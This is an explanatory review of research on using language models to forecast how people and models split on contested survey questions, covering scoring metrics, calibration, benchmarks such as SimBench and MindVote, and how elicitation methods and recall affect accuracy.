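# Can language models accurately predict the spread of human and model opinion on contested questions?

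## What is predicted and how a prediction is scored

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Since 2022, researchers have also used them to predict opinion. A researcher gives the model a survey question and a description of a population, and the model estimates how many people will choose each answer. A language model used this way is called a simulator. Survey researchers want simulators for trying out questionnaires and for estimating opinion in small groups that ordinary samples barely reach. People who supervise AI systems want to know whether a model can predict other models' answers or its own.

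Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally, 9% were more excited, and 1% gave no answer. This is a contested question, meaning that informed people disagree about it and there is no answer key to settle it. The shares 52, 37 and 9 are the opinion distribution of US adults on the question. Even so, a forecast of those shares can be checked against the survey result. For example, a prediction that 70% would be more concerned is wrong by 18 percentage points.

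A model can be asked to predict how Americans will split on a question, or how other language models will split if a researcher asks twenty of them. It can also be asked to predict how often it will pick each option itself if given the same question a hundred times in fresh conversations. This last task, self-prediction, makes sense only because a model normally picks its words with some randomness, so its repeated answers can differ.

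Repeated replies from one model can also differ much less than one would expect. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the replies were 42. The most common replies from models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The spread within one model can therefore differ from the spread across models, and neither need resemble the spread among people.

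### Holding an opinion and forecasting one

A model's own answer to a question is easy to confuse with its forecast of other people's answers, partly because early research measured both with the same tools. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the USA, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it. The model's figure would be off by more than 80 points as a forecast of Russian answers, but the model wasn't asked for that forecast, and the figure is neither right nor wrong as its own view.

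Durmus and colleagues then asked the model for a prediction instead of its own opinion by adding a line before the question that asked how someone from a named country would respond. On average, the model's answers moved toward those of the named country, though they sometimes overshot. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% when it answered for itself and 73.9% when it answered as a Russian. The prediction overstated Russian disapproval, since about 31% of Russians say it is unacceptable.

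The companion paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew's US panel with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Santurkar and colleagues warned against trying to maximise their score for how closely a model matches the public, because nobody has shown that a model *ought* to answer as the average American does. That caution is right for opinions but doesn't apply to forecasts, which are better the closer they are to the real share of people giving each answer.

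### How researchers get a forecast out of a model

The most direct way to get a prediction is to ask the model for percentages. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, named the target group, gave the question and its options, and told the model to return a whole-number percentage for each option, summing to 100. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, introduced this kind of stated forecast as a distinct method. They also tried a variant in which the model writes 30 answers in a row, starting for example with ABBBA, and the researcher counts them.

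A second way skips what the model writes and reads the probabilities underneath. Before a model prints a word it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the options carry the letters A to D, the researcher reads the log probability $\ell_i$ of each letter and rescales, so that the options sum to one:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

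A model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to a question's answer options. Santurkar and colleagues left the "refused" option out of this distribution and compared refusals separately. If a company doesn't expose the probabilities, a researcher can approximate them by asking the question many times and counting the answers. When the prompt doesn't mention a group, the distribution describes the model's own answers, which are what self-prediction tries to predict. If the prompt does name a group, the distribution is a forecast of how that group would answer.

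The last method, persona sampling, is also the oldest. It has the model answer as many described individuals, one after another, and adds up the answers. In *Out of One, Many* (2022, published in a political science journal in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They took real respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and wrote each one a short first-person backstory with details such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. The model then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the result a silicon sample.

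The backstories solve a particular problem. The people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model's raw answers reflect the wrong mix of people. In symbols, with $V$ for the vote and $B$ for the backstory,

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Argyle and colleagues used the model to estimate $P(V \mid B)$, the probability that a person of kind $B$ votes $V$, and the survey to estimate $P(B)$, the share of people who are of that kind. The method works only to the extent that the model estimates $P(V \mid B)$ correctly.

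GPT-3's overall vote shares were close to those of the survey's respondents. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among respondents. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020, a year after its training data ended. These results are impressive for a 2020 model, but much of the accuracy came from the backstories, which included party and ideology. In 2020, the simulated vote matched the real respondent's vote for 97% of strong partisans and 53% of pure independents, the latter only slightly better than chance.

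Later persona studies often let the simulated person answer in free text. Grief-Albert and colleagues collected 100 such answers per question and had another language model sort each one into a survey option. This avoids the bias caused by option letters and their order, but it introduces sorting errors. The sorting model agreed with a human expert on 74% of a test sample. Estimating a distribution by counting answers is also noisy, even with a perfect simulator. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 draws from the *true* distribution would put about 11.5% of the population under the wrong option on average.

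The choice of method matters a good deal, because the same model often does better when it states percentages than when a researcher calculates them from its own answers. It also helps explain why the literature remains unsettled. *Out of One, Many* led to many follow-up studies, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 of them that found mixed evidence, with good matches on some outcomes and distorted pictures of groups on others.

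### Base models and post-trained models

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of model used. A base model has learned only to continue text. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant, and nearly every model the public uses is post-trained. The two kinds need different prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave base models the beginning of an interview transcript to continue in the participant's voice, and instructed post-trained models to simulate a participant.

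Post-training makes a model's answers more alike. Santurkar and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's post-trained models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Jang and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo-2, at successive stages of its training. They asked it to draw answers at random from distributions given in the prompt, and measured how much of the probability it put on the wrong answer. That share was 24% for the base model and rose to 32%, 41% and 44% over three stages of post-training.

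This does not make post-trained models worse forecasters. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three matched pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the base model's interview answers put 27% of the population under the wrong option on average, against 43% for the post-trained model. When the two models had to state percentages instead, the error was 22% for the base model and 19% for the post-trained one. In one of the smaller pairs, the base model did slightly better on stated percentages. Only the large companies can run the comparison on the strongest models, because they don't release the base versions. Still, how accurately the same underlying model predicts opinion depends on which version a researcher uses and whether it gives interview answers or states percentages.

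### Distance between a forecast and a poll

Suppose a question has $K$ options. Let $p_i$ be the real share that chose option $i$ and $q_i$ the forecast share. The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average miss per option:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation distance is half the sum of the same misses:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

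The sum is halved because every person wrongly added to one option is missing from another and would otherwise be counted twice. TV runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the population that the forecast puts under the wrong answer. The percentages in the comparison of base and post-trained models above are total variation distances. Mean absolute error equals $2\,\text{TV}/K$, so the same TV gives a smaller mean absolute error on a question with more options, which is a reason to be wary of averages over questions with different numbers of options.

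Neither formula contains any information about which options are neighbours. Many survey questions have an order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all". If everyone answered "a great deal", a forecast of "a fair amount" for everyone would be a near miss and a forecast of "not at all" a disaster, yet both have a TV of 1. Santurkar and colleagues gave this example as their reason for using Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale people have to move to turn the forecast into the real result. With options in order, one adds up the differences between the running totals:

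$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}(p_j - q_j)\right|$$

The factor $1/(K-1)$ normalises the distance, so that 1 means everybody sits at the wrong end of the scale.

Suppose a question has three ordered options, the real split is 50/30/20 and the forecast is 70/20/10. The forecast misses by 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. Mean absolute error is the average of these misses, 13.3 points, and total variation (TV) is half their sum, 0.20. Wasserstein distance compares running totals, which are 0.50 and 0.80 for the real split and 0.70 and 0.90 for the forecast. The differences, 0.20 and 0.10, sum to 0.30, and dividing by 2, the number of steps from the first option to the last, gives 0.15. Put another way, the forecast places 20 of every 100 people under the wrong option. Correcting it would move ten of them one step and ten of them two steps, a total of 30 steps out of a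 possible 200.

Two more forecasts with the same 20 misplaced people show what the order adds.

| Forecast (real split 50/30/20) | Mean absolute error | Total variation | Normalised Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/10/20 | 13.3 points | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70/20/10 | 13.3 points | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 70/30/0 | 13.3 points | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the last column differs between the rows. The forecaster confused neighbouring options in the first row, but in the last row it moved a fifth of the population from one end of the scale to the other. The measure works only if the options are first put in the right order. Pew lists "equally concerned and excited" last, though it belongs in the middle. Santurkar and colleagues moved hedging options like this to the midpoint of the scale before computing anything.

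Other studies use different scores. Durmus and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon distance, which also ignores any ordering among the answer options. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used squared error, which penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. It then converted the error into respondent worth, the number of randomly chosen people whose pooled answers would be as accurate on average as the simulator.

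A raw score means little without a baseline. Santurkar and colleagues report closeness as one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance. On the AI question, the forecast of 70/20/10 would score 0.85, while giving each of Pew's three answers a third, which requires no knowledge of opinion, would score 0.78. A nearly even split also matched real answers well in *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), which asked an open model for percentages without naming a country and ranked 66 countries and regions by how well those percentages fitted. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because both the Mongolian answers and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly over the options.

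A forecast should therefore at least beat one that gives every option an equal share. On Meister and colleagues' benchmark, that baseline had a TV of 0.363, and the best model they tested had a TV of 0.226. A forecast that put everybody on the answer that was actually most popular did far worse than equal shares, at about 0.71, so a forecast can identify the leading answer and still be far off on how people split.

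### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities or percentages match what then happens. Writers on opinion forecasts use the word for three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) did the most to distinguish them.

In the strictest sense, a forecast is calibrated when the share it predicts for each option matches the real share. Baan and colleagues measure the gap on each question with total variation distance, so calibration in this sense is the same as accuracy.

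In a weaker sense, a forecast is accurate if it contains the right *amount* of disagreement. The usual measure is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when all options have equal shares. The real split of 50/30/20 has an entropy of 1.49 bits and the forecast of 70/20/10 has 1.16, so the forecast shows too much consensus. As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out, entropy ignores which option has which share. A forecast of 20/30/50 would have exactly the right entropy but give the largest share to the wrong option, and its TV of 0.30 is worse than that of the overconfident forecast. Entropy is still useful for finding out whether a model predicts too much or too little consensus. On the World Values Survey, a large international opinion study, Liu and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the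 percentages that models stated, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answer distributions.

The third sense concerns confidence: does the model know when its forecast is likely to be wrong? The standard statistic is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by stated confidence and compares confidence with success in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

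Calibration error is zero when predictions made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. On contested questions, this measure can penalize a perfect forecast if the most popular answer is counted as correct and the model's largest predicted share is treated as its confidence. Suppose opinion on every question splits 50/30/20 and a model predicts exactly that. Its top answer is always the most popular one, so its accuracy is 1. Its confidence is only 0.5, so its calibration error is 0.5.

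Baan and colleagues showed this on real data, using sentence pairs for which 100 people per pair had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. A forecaster given the true human shares got a calibration error of 0.25, while an ordinary trained classifier scored better, at 0.14. Rescaling the classifier's probabilities, a common repair, cut its calibration error to 0.03 but only reduced its average distance from the human shares from 0.26 to 0.22.

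For opinion forecasts, confidence has to describe the likely size of the error. A model might give each forecast a probability that every predicted share lies within five points of the poll, and a researcher could then check whether forecasts marked 80% succeed about 80% of the time. This is arguably the kind of accuracy that matters most to anyone who acts on a forecast, because errors are concentrated in a few questions. For the best simulator that Bang and colleagues tested on older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the total squared error. Forecasts would be much more useful if users could tell which questions those were. A second model's forecasts don't identify them, because when the best simulator missed by more than five points, the runner-up erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

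### The poll as a yardstick

All of these scores treat the published poll as the truth, which it only approximates. The easiest part of the gap to quantify is chance. If $n$ people answer at random from a population with true shares $p_i$, the expected squared error of the poll, summed over the options, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Bang and colleagues calculate that when opinion is split 60/40, a survey of 100 people typically misses the true share for each option by 4.9 points. Halving that error takes four times as many respondents. Pew's sample of 3,488 has a margin of error of 1.8 points, which is small compared with a simulator's usual errors. Results for subgroups rest on far fewer people, so even a perfect simulator would appear to miss. Bang and colleagues subtract the expected noise before scoring.

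Poll results also depend on who takes part and how the question is worded, and no subtraction can remove these effects. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI, all with randomly recruited respondents. All five found more negative than positive views, so the direction is well supported, but the percentages differed. Pew, which offers a middle answer, found 9% on the positive side. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI will do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. A simulator therefore has to predict the answers to a particular wording with particular options, and a good estimate of general public opinion can still score badly. Polls that let anyone sign up are a worse basis for scoring. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to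 its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. An accurate simulator that predicted 3% would appear to be off by 17 points if it were scored against the first poll.

Opinion also changes over time. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, so a prediction that matched the first figure exactly would have been 14 points too low within eight months. A model's training text can also be newer than the survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues scored models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 against answers that Pew had collected in 2019.

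A prediction's measured error can depend heavily on the benchmark. In the 2020 silicon sample, GPT-3 gave Trump 47.2%, which was six points too high by the survey that Argyle and colleagues used but close to his official share of the two-party vote, about 47.7%. The survey was the proper comparison because the backstories came from its respondents.

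## Comparisons with surveys already published

The cheapest way to test a simulator is to score it against published surveys, because this requires no new interviews. But the model may have been trained on those results, so a high score can come from recall. Failures are easier to interpret, since a model that can't match published results either never learned them or can't use them.

### SimBench

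*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 datasets, with answers from people in more than 130 countries, into one multiple-choice format. They include OpinionQA, the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled; GlobalOpinionQA, the cross-national questions of Durmus and colleagues; and large surveys from Africa, Latin America and Europe. Other datasets, such as those on gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes, have little to do with opinion. Models predict how each dataset's whole population answered in one part of the benchmark (7,167 cases), and how people who share one attribute, such as an age band or a religion, answered in the other (6,343 cases).

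The score compares a forecast $q$ with one that gives every option an equal share, $u$:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(p,q)}{\text{TV}(p,u)}\right)$$

A perfect forecast scores 100, a forecast of equal shares scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is then zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole dataset.

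Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, scored 40.8, the highest of 45 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions put 19% of people under the wrong option on average, compared with 35% for a prediction that gives every option an equal share.

That average covers a wide range of scores. The same model scored 67 on OpinionQA's American opinion questions, 48 on the African survey, 20 on the Latin American one and 5.5 on choices between gambles. On one set of moral dilemmas it scored −38, so a user would have done much better by assuming an even split. American opinion questions are therefore among the easiest in the benchmark, and the headline score of 40 out of 100 understates how well models do on them.

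The most relevant result for contested questions comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. They sorted the questions by how divided people were, measured as entropy divided by its maximum. Where people nearly agreed, the post-trained models scored up to 40 points higher. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above about 0.8 the base models did better. Pew's question about AI in daily life falls in that range, at 0.84.

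This doesn't prove that post-training destroys knowledge of disagreement. The post-trained models stated percentages, while Hu and colleagues read the base models' forecasts from their token probabilities, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of method. A base model without any knowledge of opinion will also score well on evenly divided questions if it spreads its probability evenly. No base model scored above 16 overall.

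The five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting one group's answers than when predicting the whole population's answers to the same question. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and political ideology (5.0), and small for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions. Even the drop for religious practice is small given that the best model scored 59 points below a perfect score.

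Hu and colleagues also examined which other abilities go with good forecasting. SimBench scores correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam of knowledge and reasoning, and at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. This suggests that predicting opinion takes broad knowledge of the world, but the 0.939 correlation is based on only eight models. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99, which is too wide to rank one exam above another with any confidence.

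The link between general ability and simulation accuracy looks less uniform in a larger comparison. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 35 open base models on the World Values Survey, psychology experiments and a long-running study of American adults. The correlation ranged from 0 to 0.85 depending on the task and the population, and it was weakest for populations that appear little in the training text. Even a high correlation wouldn't rule out recall, because models that remember more of what they have read also do better on knowledge exams.

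### Newer models and other countries

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost two years old. In November 2026, Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models, including the strongest public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on some survey questions from SimBench and the US General Social Survey. They reported respondent worth instead of SimBench scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest worth, 23, compared with 4.4 for predicting equal shares.

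A rough conversion puts the two models on one scale. A prediction's worth in respondents is inversely proportional to its squared error. On OpinionQA, predicting equal shares is worth 3 respondents and Claude Fable 5.2's prediction is worth 79, so Claude's squared error is about 26 times smaller and its typical error about five times smaller. This error ratio corresponds to a SimBench score of about 81.

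| Survey | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SimBench score | Claude Fable 5.2, respondent worth | Claude Fable 5.2, converted to a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (United States) | 67 | 79 | 81 |
| European Social Survey | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| International Social Survey Programme | 42 | 27 | 57 |
| Afrobarometer | 48 | 17 | 55 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 44 | 13 | 48 |
| Latinobarómetro | 20 | 17 | 43 |

The two studies used different selections of questions, and the converted scores are probably too low because squaring gives extra weight to the few very large misses. So small differences in the table don't mean anything. But the newer model does better on every survey, and the gap between the United States and most of the world hasn't closed. A worth of 13 to 17 is equivalent to a poll of only 13 to 17 people.

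Bang and colleagues also tried a baseline that uses no model and predicts a country's answers from another country's real answers to the same question. This baseline was as informative as a sample of 10 respondents, which was better than any of the five open models they tested. A published survey from a similar country is therefore probably a better first choice than a small open model.

Other studies find the same difference between countries. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) scored models' stated percentages by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Errors were 0.011 to 0.023 on the US General Social Survey and 0.037 to 0.046 on the World Values Survey. Ziems and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power predict World Values Survey answers better, but improve more slowly for under-represented populations. Larger models should therefore keep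 improving for all countries, but the gaps between countries should not close soon.

Average distances can hide a model's failure to predict rare answers. All nine models in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) left out answer categories that real respondents to the European Social Survey use. If few people choose a missing category, the error hardly changes the overall score, but it matters a lot to a researcher studying that minority.

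### Online polls and changes of mind

Formal surveys deliberately remove context so that everybody answers the same question under the same conditions. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2026), a benchmark, instead uses polls posted on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo between 2019 and 2025. Mao, Tao and Wang kept 1,959 polls that had more than 100 votes and naturally ordered options, then translated each into the other platform's language, for a total of 3,918. One Reddit poll, with 6,567 votes, asked how threatened people felt by AI replacing their job. Along with each poll, the models received notes about the topic and the platform's users.

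Mao and colleagues scored 15 models by one minus the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual vote shares. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.892, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored 0.891. Predicting equal shares for every option scored 0.701, and repeated samples of the real votes scored 0.972, which is roughly the best possible result given random variation. The top models therefore closed about 70% of the gap between those two scores. They were much worse at naming the winning option, which o3 got right in 58% of polls. Models did better on social issues and lifestyle than on technology and entertainment, where slang and community habits matter more.

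These are forecasts of opinion among people who click on a poll, which is a legitimate target but not the same as public opinion. A model can do well by taking into account that Reddit's users are young and interested in technology.

All these tests compare a forecast with opinion at a single point in time. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether models can predict how opinions change. They used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered US voters answered a questionnaire, received balanced briefings on five policy areas, deliberated and answered again. Wali and Tayyab gave language models the participants' 13 recorded attributes and the same briefings, then compared the models' shifts with the participants' shifts on 72 questions.

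The clearest results come from five questions about supporters of the opposing party, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. A negative shift means less hostility.

| Who answered | Average shift after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

People became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. The other three models' simulated voters also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did. Wali and Tayyab argue that the models retrieve a stereotype of a partisan instead of working out how a person would respond to the arguments.

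In one check, they replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and the simulated voters of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile. These articles moved the simulated voters more than three times as far as real briefings and deliberation moved people. Part of the measured shift therefore seems to come from having any long text in the prompt, so the sizes in the table are weak evidence of how models weigh arguments. The human participants also talked to one another, but the results were similar when simulated voters saw one another's answers. Even so, a simulator that reproduces opinions before a campaign may be badly wrong about opinions after it.

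### Correcting forecasts with real answers

If a model's errors follow a pattern, real survey data can be used to correct some of the error. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, did this without changing the model. Suppose a model says that 60% of people trust doctors a lot, 20% somewhat, 20% not much and none not at all, and the real shares are 25, 50, 10 and 15. Each answer gives a pair of numbers, such as 60 and 25 for "a lot". A regression fitted to many such pairs estimates the real share from the percentage the model states. Kambhatla and colleagues then applied the regression to questions they had held back and rescaled the results to sum to 100.

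The study tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey about science and health, and scored alignment as one minus normalised Wasserstein distance, in percent. When prompts named the group, the correction raised the average score of stated percentages from 81.1 to 86.2 across five models, the main one from each of five families. Weak models gained the most. On OpinionQA, the score of the small open model OLMo-2 7B rose from 68.5 to 81.5, while that of Claude 3.5, the best of the five, fell from 91.9 to 91.6. Scores for distributions built from repeated single answers, which are far too concentrated before correction, rose from 64.0 to 84.7. Between one and ten real distributions were usually enough to fit the formula.

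The correction needs so few examples because it is crude. Its only input is the percentage the model stated, so it can reduce overconfidence but can't supply missing knowledge. In some cases it may have discarded the model's forecast. On the World Values Survey, with prompts that named no group, nine of the fifteen combinations of model and method had a corrected score of exactly 80.3, although their uncorrected scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. Four different models are unlikely to have reached the same score by predicting better. The formula may instead have learned to return the same share for every option, which would produce identical scores.

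The correction also improves alignment with some populations and reduces it with others. Averaged over the five models, alignment with Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while alignment with Northern Europe fell from 86.2 to 84.1. These figures come from prompts that named no region, so they measure how closely a model's generic forecast resembles each region's answers, not how well the model can predict Central Africans' answers when asked to.

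Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on human answers. The evidence is mixed on whether this helps in new settings. Mao and colleagues took three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on opinion surveys and tested them on social media polls. All three did worse than ordinary post-trained models of the same size and family. For Llama 3 70B, for example, the survey-tuned version scored 0.805 and the ordinary version 0.844. Mao and colleagues call this a specialisation pitfall. But the survey-tuned versions started from base models, and the test required them to follow instructions, reason step by step and fill in a structured form, so some of the deficit may come from trouble with the format.

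In a similar case, SimBench tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5, up from 1.2 for the base model, but the same base model scored 16.6 after ordinary post-training. Centaur kept the base model's spread of answers on divisive questions, while the model with ordinary post-training did well on questions where people agree. No model in these studies combined both strengths.

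Later work gets better results by training models to match the whole distribution of answers or by training them on data close to the target. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, statistical correction and fine-tuning, starting from a small pilot sample of a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. Fine-tuning gave the best balance between matching the overall shares of answers, matching individuals and preserving the relationships between variables, though its quality varied across parts of the sample.

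The most ambitious attempt is Chiron, released in November by Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Social science papers usually publish means and standard deviations without the individual answers, so Ye and colleagues generated artificial respondents whose answers match the published statistics and trained the model to reproduce that spread. Spread matters in experiments because researchers usually report an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. If simulated people are too alike, the divisor is too small and the effect looks too large. On held-out studies, Chiron's average error in effect size was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general models. The result shows that training can restore lost variation, but these studies were experiments rather than opinion surveys, so it is still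 unknown whether the training also improves forecasts of divided public opinion.

### Reasoning, following the prompt, and recall

A correct forecast could come from knowledge of the people polled, hints in the prompt, or a memorized result. In *Reliability of Distribution Predictions by LLMs*, Suzuki, Katayama and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the first two. They had ten open models forecast the results of 714 three-option polls from Yahoo! News in Japan. Every model's forecasts improved when the prompt included hints about the result, such as which option got the most votes, or a written explanation of why.

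Suzuki and colleagues then made the hints false. In one poll, 81% of voters expected the Dodgers to win baseball's World Series, 14% chose the Yankees and 5% weren't sure. The reversed version put 81% under "not sure", and the models had to explain this invented result and then predict the shares from their explanation. The predictions were scored against the invented shares. A model that only follows the prompt should score as well as before, while one that draws on its own knowledge should shift its predictions toward more plausible shares and score worse.

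Scores fell, and they fell more when the highest and lowest shares were swapped than when only the top two were. The false explanations had less effect on larger models and on models with more post-training on human preferences. Smaller models' forecasts tended to follow whatever the prompt contained. So the larger models' forecasts draw on something beyond the prompt.

It is harder to say what causes the resistance. It could come from knowledge that few baseball followers have no opinion about the Dodgers, or from memory of the poll itself, since the polls were public and dated from 2020 to 2024. Resistance isn't always good either, because a forecaster should follow reliable information about a surprising result, and the test can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. Its clearest lesson is that forecasts from small models may only repeat the assumptions in the question.

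The more serious objection to everything in this section is that models may be recalling published results instead of predicting them. Hu and colleagues give four reasons to think recall plays little part in SimBench. First, most of the data is archived in specialised files that web scrapers don't read as text. Second, a model that had seen thousands of individual answers would still have to add them up for the right group. Third, scores on OpinionQA, the dataset most likely to be in the training text, are far from perfect. Fourth, accuracy rises smoothly with model size across many datasets.

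The second reason is strong for unusual subgroups, whose results may never have been published. The others are weaker. Pew publishes its national percentages on ordinary web pages, whatever the format of the underlying files. Partial recall would raise a score without making it perfect. Larger models also memorize more of their training text, so recall would also make scores rise smoothly with size. The gap between the United States and other countries fits both explanations, because the web holds more American opinions and more American poll results.

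The models' failures are evidence that recall alone does not explain their successes. The results of America in One Room were public years before Wali and Tayyab's test, yet no model reproduced them. But some recall seems likely. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as answers from 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, one of the most widely cited surveys in the world, compared with between 13 and 79 respondents on the six other survey programmes that Bang and colleagues used. A gap that large is hard to explain unless the model remembered some of the answers.

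## Experiments on how the prediction is asked for

Some experiments keep the model and the question fixed and change only how the prediction is requested. The wording of the request doesn't change which published polls the model has memorized, so these experiments test how much of the model's information about opinion is reflected in its forecast. The differences between methods are large, often larger than those between models.

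### Describing a spread and producing one

Meister and colleagues began with a test that needs no knowledge of opinion. They told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. A model that followed the instruction would assign that probability to the token for heads, but the actual token probabilities were far off. The same model came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

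They then repeated the comparison with opinions. Their benchmark combined 100 contentious questions from Pew's American panel, 100 from cross-national surveys, and 346 people's ratings of how likely they were to read various books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats or women, and one version also showed the model that group's real answers to five similar questions. These were the average errors, in total variation distance:

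| Model | Stated percentages | Row of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every forecast from raw token probabilities was worse than the equal-shares baseline of 0.363. Judging GPT-4 by its token probabilities alone greatly underestimates how well it can predict the spread of opinion.

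Most of GPT-4's trouble was overconcentration. Temperature scaling divides each log probability by a constant $T$ before rescaling:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution without changing the order of the options. This cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's only fell from 0.495 to 0.469. A very large $T$ would have produced equal shares and an error of 0.363, so the chosen temperature evidently didn't suit Llama 3 70B.

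Part of the gap between stated percentages and rows of answers is due to chance, since even 30 draws from the true distribution have an error of about 0.115. If this error is independent of the model's own, combining the two raises GPT-4's error for stated percentages from 0.229 to roughly 0.26, more than half of the way to the 0.278 for its rows of answers. For Claude 3 Opus, the combined error is 0.25, well short of 0.325, so even allowing for chance, Claude was much worse at producing rows of answers with the right spread than at stating the percentages.

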